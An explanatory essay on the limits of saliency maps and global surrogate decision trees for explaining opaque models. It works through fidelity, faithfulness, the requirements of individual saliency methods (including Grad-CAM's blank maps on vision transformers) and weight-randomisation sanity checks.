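# Limits of model-specific saliency maps and of global surrogate decision trees as explanations of opaque models

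## Opaque decision models and two ways of explaining them

An opaque model, or black box, is a predictive model whose inner workings people either cannot see or cannot follow. Such models score borrowers for banks and rate defendants for courts. Saliency maps and global surrogate trees are two especially common tools for explaining them. A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the prediction. For images, the scores form a heatmap over the picture. A global surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to imitate the whole model, in the hope that reading the tree can substitute for reading the model.

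In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is 22, works as a clerk, has an income of 800 and owns no car. The bank feeds these four values into its model, which returns "deny". If the model is a random forest or a neural network, the bank's data scientists can print out every number inside it and still be unable to give the applicant the reason for the refusal, which explanation tools have to supply.

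What would count as the reason? Lawmakers and regulators have had to settle this in practice, and they have settled it differently. From January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny a loan, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). For this applicant that means a list of four items, with no indication of which one was decisive. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, asked for more. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) a lender's reasons had to be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". (The bureau withdrew an earlier circular, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.)

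The European Union's highest court went further still in a case about a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and providing the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

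Guidotti and colleagues offer the clerk something close to what the court describes. Their explanation is a rule (age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900, therefore deny) and two changes, either of which would have changed the answer to "grant": an income above 900, or being an employer instead of a clerk. The explanation is short, and the clerk could act on it. But the rule comes from a second, simpler model, which the researchers trained to copy the bank's model for similar applicants. The rule therefore gives the reason for the refusal only to the extent that the copy is accurate.

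### Trees, forests and networks

That second model is a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. The tree in the loan example starts with "is the applicant 25 or younger?". For young clerks, the next question is whether income exceeds 900. For older applicants, the questions concern income and, for those who earn less, a car. Every route ends in a leaf that holds a decision. This tree has seven leaves and a depth of three, so no applicant faces more than three questions. People regard trees as readable because any route from top to leaf converts directly into an if-then rule. Trees soon become harder to read as they grow, since a tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves and a tree of depth 11 can have 2,048.

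A random forest consists of many decision trees, often a hundred or more, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. Its output is the majority vote or the average of the trees' outputs. A reader could follow any one tree, but to account for a single refusal they would have to trace its path through every tree and then explain the vote.

A neural network, by contrast, passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights set by training, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The two designs that matter most for heatmaps both process images. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture, so each layer produces a grid of local features whose positions correspond to positions in the picture. A vision transformer (ViT), a design introduced in 2020, cuts the picture into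 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use attention to exchange information among all the patches. Each patch receives a weighted mixture of the others, and the network computes the weights afresh for every image. So even in an early layer, the numbers at one patch's position may derive from a distant part of the picture.

### What an explanation covers and what it needs

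A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, while a local one, such as the rule for the clerk, covers a single decision. If the bank wanted to know how its model treats young applicants in general, it would need a global explanation or many local ones.

The other distinction is whether a method needs access to the model's internals. A model-specific method reads particular internal parts, such as the feature grids of a CNN, so it works only on models that have them. A model-agnostic method submits cases to the model and uses only those inputs and the resulting outputs. The University of Pisa still uses these two distinctions to teach explanation methods in its 2025/26 data-mining course.

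Readers can easily misjudge which methods are model-agnostic, because inventors tend to present a method for the model they were working with. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, point out that several procedures for turning a neural network into a decision tree don't use the network's internals and so would work equally well on any other model. Elsewhere that year, the same group described global surrogates as generally not agnostic, but by the survey's own definition that description doesn't fit most of the tree methods for neural networks. A saliency map in the usual sense is local and model-specific, whereas a global surrogate tree is global and, in many versions, model-agnostic. Since the two tools have little in common except their purpose, there is no reason to expect them to fail in the same way.

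### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. An explanation that convinces the judge but is false may be the worst outcome. Similarly, "Your income is too low" sounds reasonable to the clerk, but if the forest relied on age, the clerk may find better-paid work and still get the same decision.

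Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot show that it describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation cannot show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this map because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the map is designed to contain no information about how the model works.

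That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the parts of the input that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and results can differ between tasks and models, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation does not match the model. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of declaring it unfaithful after one counterexample. That standard seems right for both saliency maps and surrogate trees, since a single bad heatmap, or a single loan on which tree and forest disagree, proves little about the method.

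### Fidelity

For surrogates there is a number to work with. Call the opaque model $f$ and the surrogate $g$, and let $D$ be a probability distribution over inputs. Fidelity is the probability that the two give the same output on an input from $D$:

$$\text{fidelity}_D(g,f) = P_{x\sim D}\,[\,g(x)=f(x)\,]$$

To estimate it, one draws inputs from $D$, runs both models on each and counts how often they agree. (Some papers report an F1 score in place of this simple share. F1 combines two kinds of error on one class of outputs, and it can come out a good deal lower than the share.)

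Fidelity does not depend on the true outcome $y$, which here is whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Accuracy, $P[\,g(x)=y\,]$, measures agreement with that outcome and can vary while fidelity stays the same. Suppose the bank's model was wrong on 200 of 1,000 past loans, and a surrogate tree disagrees with the model on 100 of the 1,000, giving it a fidelity of 90%. If the model was wrong on all 100 of those loans, the tree is right on 900 loans, compared with the model's 800. If the model was right on all 100, the tree is right on only 700. The tree copies the model equally well in both cases, so a bank that reports only how well its surrogate predicts repayment has not shown that the surrogate explains the model.

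Fidelity also depends on $D$. Suppose a tree and a forest disagree on half of all applicants under 21 and on nobody else. If those applicants make up 4% of the total, fidelity is 98%. At a branch beside a university, where they make up 60%, fidelity is 70% for the same two models. A fidelity figure is therefore close to meaningless without its distribution. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) give a toy example in which a tree with seven leaves agrees with a black box 92% of the time. They measured this on an evenly spaced grid of points across the range of the data, but they warn against doing so in general. For a loan model, such a grid would give a 19-year-old with an enormous income the same weight as a typical applicant.

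A surrogate's fidelity does not guarantee its faithfulness. If a surrogate reaches a different decision from the model, it does not describe how the model reached its own. But inferring matching grounds from matching decisions requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose that in the bank's files every clerk earns 900 or less and everyone else earns more. A tree that splits only on job will then agree perfectly with a model that uses only an income cutoff of 900, but the two will disagree when a clerk with an income of 1,200 applies.

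### Two complaints from 2018

In 2018, researchers in Pisa, including Riccardo Guidotti and Dino Pedreschi, published several papers on explaining black-box decision systems. Two criticisms from these papers have become common objections to heatmaps and surrogate trees.

In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues write that methods for producing saliency masks are "always not generalizable and often strictly tied with the particular type of network". The methods they compared support this fairly well. All five saliency methods in their comparison table explain deep neural networks; four take images and one takes text. One of the image methods requires changes to the network's architecture, and another requires access to its intermediate layers. But "always" covers several different limits. A method that reads the inside of a neural network cannot explain a bank's random forest, almost by definition.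 Whether it is also confined to one kind of network or one kind of data is an empirical question, and one method in the survey suggests that it need not be. Integrated Gradients, which the survey lists under a different heading, attributes a network's prediction to parts of the input, needs no modification of the network, and had already been tried on different types of data. The survey also predates vision transformers, so its comparison does not cover them.

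The claim to be tested is that when the architecture changes, or when the data are scans, time series or text instead of photographs, a heatmap method either stops working or produces maps that are no longer faithful. The second outcome is more worrying because a meaningless heatmap can look as good as a meaningful one.

Critics of surrogate trees object that one tree for the whole model is less exact than an explanation built around a single decision. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) write in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that global rule-based models are "often either inaccurate, oversimplistic proxies of the black box, or too complex". Their reasoning is that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be complicated over the whole range of applicants, but is probably simple enough near any one applicant for a small model to capture.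 If it were complicated around every applicant, they argue, the model would be fitting noise in its training data and would not be a good model. This argument is reasonable for a model that predicts well on new cases, but it does not show that the boundary as a whole is too complicated for a readable tree.

The researchers who made this complaint were also proposing a local alternative, and their measurements need reading with that in mind. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) reports that on German credit records their local method, LORE, beat a single global tree by 0.988 to 0.571 in F1 score, but by only 0.925 to 0.880 in simple agreement on the applicants being explained. Pedreschi and colleagues also describe a preliminary experiment on a random forest that sorted more than 10,000 defendants by risk of reoffending. A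 global tree trained on the whole data set had about the same fidelity as a set of local rules merged into a global explanation. The merged set had about 50 rules, while the alternatives needed about 600, so the global tree's main drawback in that case was its length.

Local explanations also have a drawback, because they give no overall picture of the model. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) concede this about their own method in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*. An auditor cannot learn how the bank treats clerks in general from the rule that explains one clerk's decision. A readable global tree would therefore be worth having even if it were somewhat inexact. The claim to be tested is that such a tree usually disagrees with the model on some decisions, and that an explanation built around one decision matches the model better around that decision. A small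 tree that agreed with its model on practically every case the model receives in use would be evidence against this claim.

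## How saliency maps are computed and what each method needs from the network

Whether a saliency method works on a new network depends largely on which parts of the network it uses. Some methods need only a differentiable network, so that derivatives can measure how a small change in the input affects the output. Others need a particular kind of unit or layer, and a few need no access to the network's internals. For an image classifier, most methods start from $S_c(x)$, the network's score for a class $c$, such as "dog", given a picture $x$.

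### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest approach is to measure how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one picture $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

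$$S_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it in a single pass from the output back to the input. A colour pixel has three entries in $w$, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest of their absolute values as the pixel's value in the heatmap.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the heatmap gives the only input no importance, although changing that input from 2 to 0 would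 lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The score of input part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the input parts add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check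 that they have taken enough steps by comparing the total of the scores with the change in the output, but this doesn't show whether they chose a good baseline.

The choice of baseline affects which pixels can receive importance. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image for photographs or all-zero word vectors for text. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, the black parts of a black dog score zero, however much the network relied on them. For the loan applicant of the previous section, it is hard to say what baseline would contain no signal.

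Both methods need gradients that exist and are informative. CNNs and vision transformers meet this condition, since training them depends on it. A random forest does not, because its output changes in steps. A tiny change in an input such as income almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For differentiable networks, gradients have the advantage of depending only on the function the network computes. Two networks with different designs therefore have identical gradient maps if they give the same output for every input, a property called implementation invariance.

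### Guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, obtained much cleaner pictures by changing how the backward pass treats ReLU units. In ordinary backpropagation, a unit blocks the backward signal if its forward input was negative. An earlier technique, deconvolution, disregards the forward input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both tests. If $x$ is the unit's forward input and $R_{\text{in}}$ the signal arriving from above, the unit passes on

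$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[x>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{in}}>0]\cdot R_{\text{in}}$$

Suppose four units had forward inputs of 2, −1, 3 and −2, and signals of 1, 4, −2 and −3 reach them from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 1, 0, −2 and 0, while deconvolution passes on 1, 4, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes on 1, 0, 0 and 0, because it keeps only positive signals, which are evidence in favour, and only at units that were active.

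However, the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Springenberg and colleagues describe it as an "imputed" version of one. It also has the flat-region problem, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because an inactive unit still blocks any signal passing back through it. The cleaner picture may also have little to do with the class being explained. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same for a photograph containing both animals.

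The rule requires ReLU units. Vision transformers generally use GELU instead, a smooth function with no sharp threshold between on and off. A program that alters only ReLU units would change nothing in such a network and would return the plain gradient, mislabeled as the rule's output.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the feature grids inside a CNN instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rely on a network with a very simple ending. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each recording where in the picture some visual feature occurs. Global average pooling reduces each grid to a single number, its average, and the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of those numbers. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an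 average, the order of summation can be swapped:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the heatmap, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture. The cells of $M_c$ add up exactly to the class score, apart from any constant term in the output layer.

Few of the popular networks of the time ended this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild three well-known CNNs. They removed the final layers, added a convolutional layer followed by pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more layers reduced it to 44.9%. A more basic problem is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, not the original one whose classifications someone wanted to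 understand.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for rebuilding. Their method, Grad-CAM, takes the weights from gradients instead of from the output layer. For each grid $A^k$ with $Z$ cells, it averages the gradient of the class score over the cells, then combines the grids and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

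A case with two grids of four cells is small enough to work by hand. The first feature occurs only in the top-left cell, with strength 2, and the second occurs in the top-right and bottom-left cells, with strength 1. Let the average gradients be 0.5 and −1, so that the first feature speaks for the class and the second against it. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

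Only the top-left cell remains, so the heatmap highlights that quarter of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they report that object localisation gets worse without it. But the ReLU also discards information. In the example, two cells held evidence against the class and one held nothing, but all three look the same in the heatmap.

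Averaging the gradients can also lose information. In a network built for CAM it loses nothing, because the score depends on every cell of a grid in the same way, and Grad-CAM matches CAM up to a scale factor. With more complicated layers on top, the gradient can vary from cell to cell. If a feature raised the score on the left of the picture and lowered it equally on the right, its average gradient would be zero and Grad-CAM would ignore it.

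Users normally apply the method to the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that deeper layers represent more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while any fully connected layers that follow don't preserve position. In VGG the last grid measures 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The network must have a late feature grid whose cells correspond to regions of the picture, and the class score must depend on that grid so that there is a gradient to average.

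### Why Grad-CAM goes blank at the end of a vision transformer

A standard vision transformer appears to supply such a grid. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through all its layers. Arranging the 196 final tokens in 14 rows of 14 gives a grid the same size as VGG's.

But the network also carries one additional token that belongs to no patch. This class token collects information from the patches through attention, and the classifier at the end reads only this token. If $z_{\text{cls}}$ is the final class token and $z_1,\dots,z_{196}$ are the final patch tokens, then

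$$S_c = w_c^{\top} z_{\text{cls}} + b_c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \ \text{ for every patch } i$$

Replacing all 196 final patch tokens with random numbers would not change the prediction. Each Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k^c$ is therefore an average of gradients that are all zero, every grid is multiplied by zero, and the heatmap is blank for every picture and every class. The patches did influence the prediction, but they did so before the layer Grad-CAM uses.

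The usual workaround is to take the patch tokens at the input to the last transformer block. Each block first mixes the tokens through attention and then processes each token separately, so the patches can still affect the class token through the last block's attention step, and the gradients are no longer zero by construction. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 heatmap methods on eight image networks, uses this approach, which is also the standard recipe in a widely used Grad-CAM software package.

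Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use the same entry point for a related method. They multiply each number in a token by its gradient and add up the products to get one score per patch. They note that the resulting map explains the classifier and the final block, but may not explain the earlier layers. Grad-CAM on a CNN has a similar gap, but the CNN's local filters tie each cell to a region of the picture. In a transformer, attention has already mixed the patches, so a bright cell shows which token mattered at the end but not where its content came from. This problem may be less serious than it sounds, because Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, cite earlier work showing that tokens keep their location information to the end of the network, thanks to the connections that carry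 each token past every layer.

Some transformers, such as Swin (2021), have no class token. Swin restricts attention to local windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage, so its last stage is a spatial grid much like a CNN's. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) therefore treat Swin as a valid target for Grad-CAM, and argue that how a network reads out its answer matters more than whether it is a CNN or a transformer. That seems right as far as the mechanics go, but the grid can be very coarse. On their 64-pixel-wide images of semiconductor wafers, Swin's last grid was two by two, no larger than the example worked by hand above.

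### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below the output, then divides each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the units' shares in every layer add up to the score being explained.

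For a layer that computes weighted sums, the basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If input $x_j$ reaches unit $k$ with weight $w_{jk}$, then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, the inputs receive relevance 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1 instead, the sum is 2 and they receive 12 and −4, which still adds up to 8. The shares can grow very large when contributions nearly cancel, so implementations commonly add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, although the shares then no longer add up exactly to the unit's relevance. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU.

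LRP also needs a rule for each other kind of layer in a network. Attention is a hard case because its output is a product of the attention weights and the tokens' contents. Both depend on the picture, so there are no fixed weights by which to divide the relevance. Early adaptations of LRP to transformers were partial. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank the attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) of a machine translation model, but propagated relevance only as far as the layer of interest, not to the input.

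AttnLRP, a version from 2024, supplies the missing rules. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, the method gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the contents. It then has to pass the weights' share through the softmax, the function that converts raw match scores between tokens into weights that sum to one. Here it replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current input. Write $m_{ij}$ for the raw match score between tokens $i$ and $j$, $a_{ik}$ for the attention weight from $i$ to $k$, and $R(\cdot)$ for the relevance of either. The match score then receives

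$$R(m_{ij}) = \sum_k \frac{R(a_{ik})}{a_{ik}}\cdot m_{ij}\,\frac{\partial a_{ik}}{\partial m_{ij}}$$

Each match score is also a product of two vectors derived from tokens, so the half-and-half rule applies again. The whole computation runs quickly. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses a close relative of AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered rules at certain layers, which takes a single backward pass.

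Software packages handle a missing rule differently. Nishankar and colleagues found that the LRP in Captum, a common explanation library, ran on none of their eight networks because each contained some component that it rejected. The AttnLRP toolbox has rules for standard attention but none for the windowed, pooled or linear variants in newer designs, and on those it can apply generic rules and still produce a map. Nishankar and colleagues left these results out of their benchmark because the scores would have been for a different algorithm. An error message is surely safer for a user who cannot tell a generic map from a proper one.

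*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP to avoid this problem. DynamicLRP attaches the rules to the elementary operations in the computation graph, the software's record of every step of a forward pass, instead of to whole layers. New layers mostly recombine existing operations, so far fewer of them should need their own rule. The paper's subtitle calls the method model-agnostic, but it requires the entire graph, so it cannot be used on a model that exposes only inputs and outputs.

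Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for a different reason, which is that it lacks implementation invariance. They construct two small networks that compute the same function and show that LRP scores the same pair of inputs differently in each. They regard such differences as artefacts because training can arrive at either version by chance. The objection largely holds if the aim is to learn which inputs the output depends on. It is weaker if the aim is to describe how the network reached its output, because that explanation arguably should depend on the network's inner steps.

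### Attention rollout

Transformers already compute attention weights, which can be used directly as a heatmap. By the later layers, however, these weights do not fully show each patch's contribution, because each token mixes information from several patches. If the class token attends strongly to patch 5, and patch 5 contains information from patch 9, the heatmap attributes none of that weight to patch 9.

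Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Let $W_l$ be the matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, in which row $i$ lists how much token $i$ takes from every other token. Each token also passes straight through the layer by way of a bypass called the residual connection, and the two researchers represent this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

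$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$. For example, a network might have two layers, a class token, and two patches, p and q. In the first layer, the class token attends equally to both patches, p attends only to q, and q attends only to itself. After mixing in the identity, the class token holds ½ of itself and ¼ of each patch, p is half p and half q, and q is unchanged. In the second layer, the class token attends only to p. Its final mixture is half its own first-layer mixture plus half of p's, or 0.25 of itself and 0.375 of each patch. Rollout therefore weights the patches equally, although the class token's raw attention in the last layer goes entirely to p.

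Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by blanking out one word at a time. For the last layer, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was 0.54 on the small model but only 0.13 on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model that they tested on judging the sentiment of sentences. Raw attention's correlation on DistilBERT was 0.09, slightly lower than rollout's, but both are too low for either method to reveal much about importance.

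The rollout formula contains the attention weights but omits the contents that tokens pass along and the processing of each token between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal states evolve. The formula also omits the class $c$, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same map whichever animal the user asks about.

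Rollout needs attention matrices that cover all pairs of tokens, and a token whose row represents the output. CNNs have neither, and Swin has no class token. In language models that generate text, each word attends only to earlier words, which biases rollout towards the start of the input, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. *AtMan* (2023) reports an attempt to adapt rollout to a generative model that takes images as well as text. The maps showed large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly for a related reason.

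### Occlusion and RISE

The methods so far all need access to the network's internals. Occlusion instead covers part of the picture and measures how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to CNNs by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording in a heatmap how far the class score falls at each position. Each position requires one call to the model. On a 224×224-pixel picture, a 16-pixel-wide square needs 196 calls if it moves 16 pixels at a time, 729 if it moves 8, and 43,681 if it moves one.

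A single square can miss evidence that occurs twice. If either of two headlights is enough for the network to recognise a car, covering one of them changes little. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, covers many regions at once, at random. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the random masks that leave it visible. With $N$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$, where 1 means visible and 0 means black, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

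$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the class, $\odot$ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Suppose the picture consists of two halves, each visible half the time, and the model's output is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with the left alone, 0.2 with the right alone and 0.1 with neither. The left half scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the right half (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A half with no influence would score 0.5, the average output over all the masks. So a RISE value means little except in comparison with other values on the same map.

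Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a small, coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarging it with soft edges and shifting it by a random amount. They don't mask pixels independently because there would be an enormous number of possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's output erratically. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the soft edges make it slightly inexact to interpret a pixel's score as the average output when that pixel is visible.

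RISE also needs one model call per mask. Englebert and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture, compared with 50 steps for integrated gradients. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, one explanation took 0.03 seconds with Grad-CAM, 0.48 with integrated gradients, 0.67 with RISE and 11 with occlusion. Methods that search for the best regions step by step can need even more calls. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that the number of calls grows with the square of the number of regions. Adding 64 regions one at a time, trying every remaining region at each step, takes 2,080 calls.

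Occlusion and RISE run unchanged on a CNN, a vision transformer or a model behind a company's web interface. So does LIME, which fits a small local model to the outputs for masked inputs. These methods assume that covering part of an image removes its content. Englebert and colleagues object that a black or grey patch is itself visual content and may happen to look like evidence for another class, which lowers the score of the class under study. Their method drops the masked patches' tokens from a transformer, so the network computes with only the remaining tokens. But it works only on networks that accept a variable number of tokens, and it designs the masks from the network's internal activations, so unlike occlusion and RISE it is model-specific.

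### Requirements compared

In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, 11 of the 13 methods produced maps on all eight networks. The other two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, applied only to the standard vision transformer. The last column below covers only failures where a method produces no map or an empty one.

| Method | What it reads | Where it is undefined or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Gradient of the class score at the input | Models without usable gradients, such as random forests |
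| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path from a baseline to the input | The same models, and inputs with no meaningful baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | Forward inputs and backward signals at ReLU units | Networks without ReLU units |
| CAM | Last feature grid and output weights | Networks without global average pooling just before the output layer |
| Grad-CAM | A late feature grid and the gradients that reach it | Models without such a grid; blank at the final patch tokens if the classifier reads only a class token |
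| LRP | Weights and activations of every layer | Networks with any layer type that has no rule |
| AttnLRP | The same, including standard attention layers | CNNs, and transformers with windowed, pooled or linear attention |
| Attention rollout | Attention matrices of all layers | CNNs, and transformers without a class token or attention across all patches |
| Occlusion | Outputs for inputs with one region covered | Only where parts of the input cannot be covered |
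| RISE | Outputs for randomly masked inputs | Only where parts of the input cannot be masked |

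## How a saliency map is tested against the model it explains

A saliency method can run without error and still produce a heatmap that misdescribes the network's decision, and looking at the heatmap doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the heatmap highlights the water. The network may really recognise boats by water, in which case the map is right and the network has a fault, or it may rely on the hull, in which case the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart. A map that highlights the hull is just as ambiguous, and probably more dangerous because people are less likely to check it.

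A saliency map's convincing appearance is weak evidence that it explains the model. The outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird" even when it comes from an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no connection with any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output with the heatmaps of several common methods and found some of them strikingly similar.

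### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a CNN trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

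Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that these two showed no change no matter how much of the network they randomised. This was partly due to a software bug that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. But in their own runs, the guided maps still stayed the same after they randomised the last layer, which determines the class.

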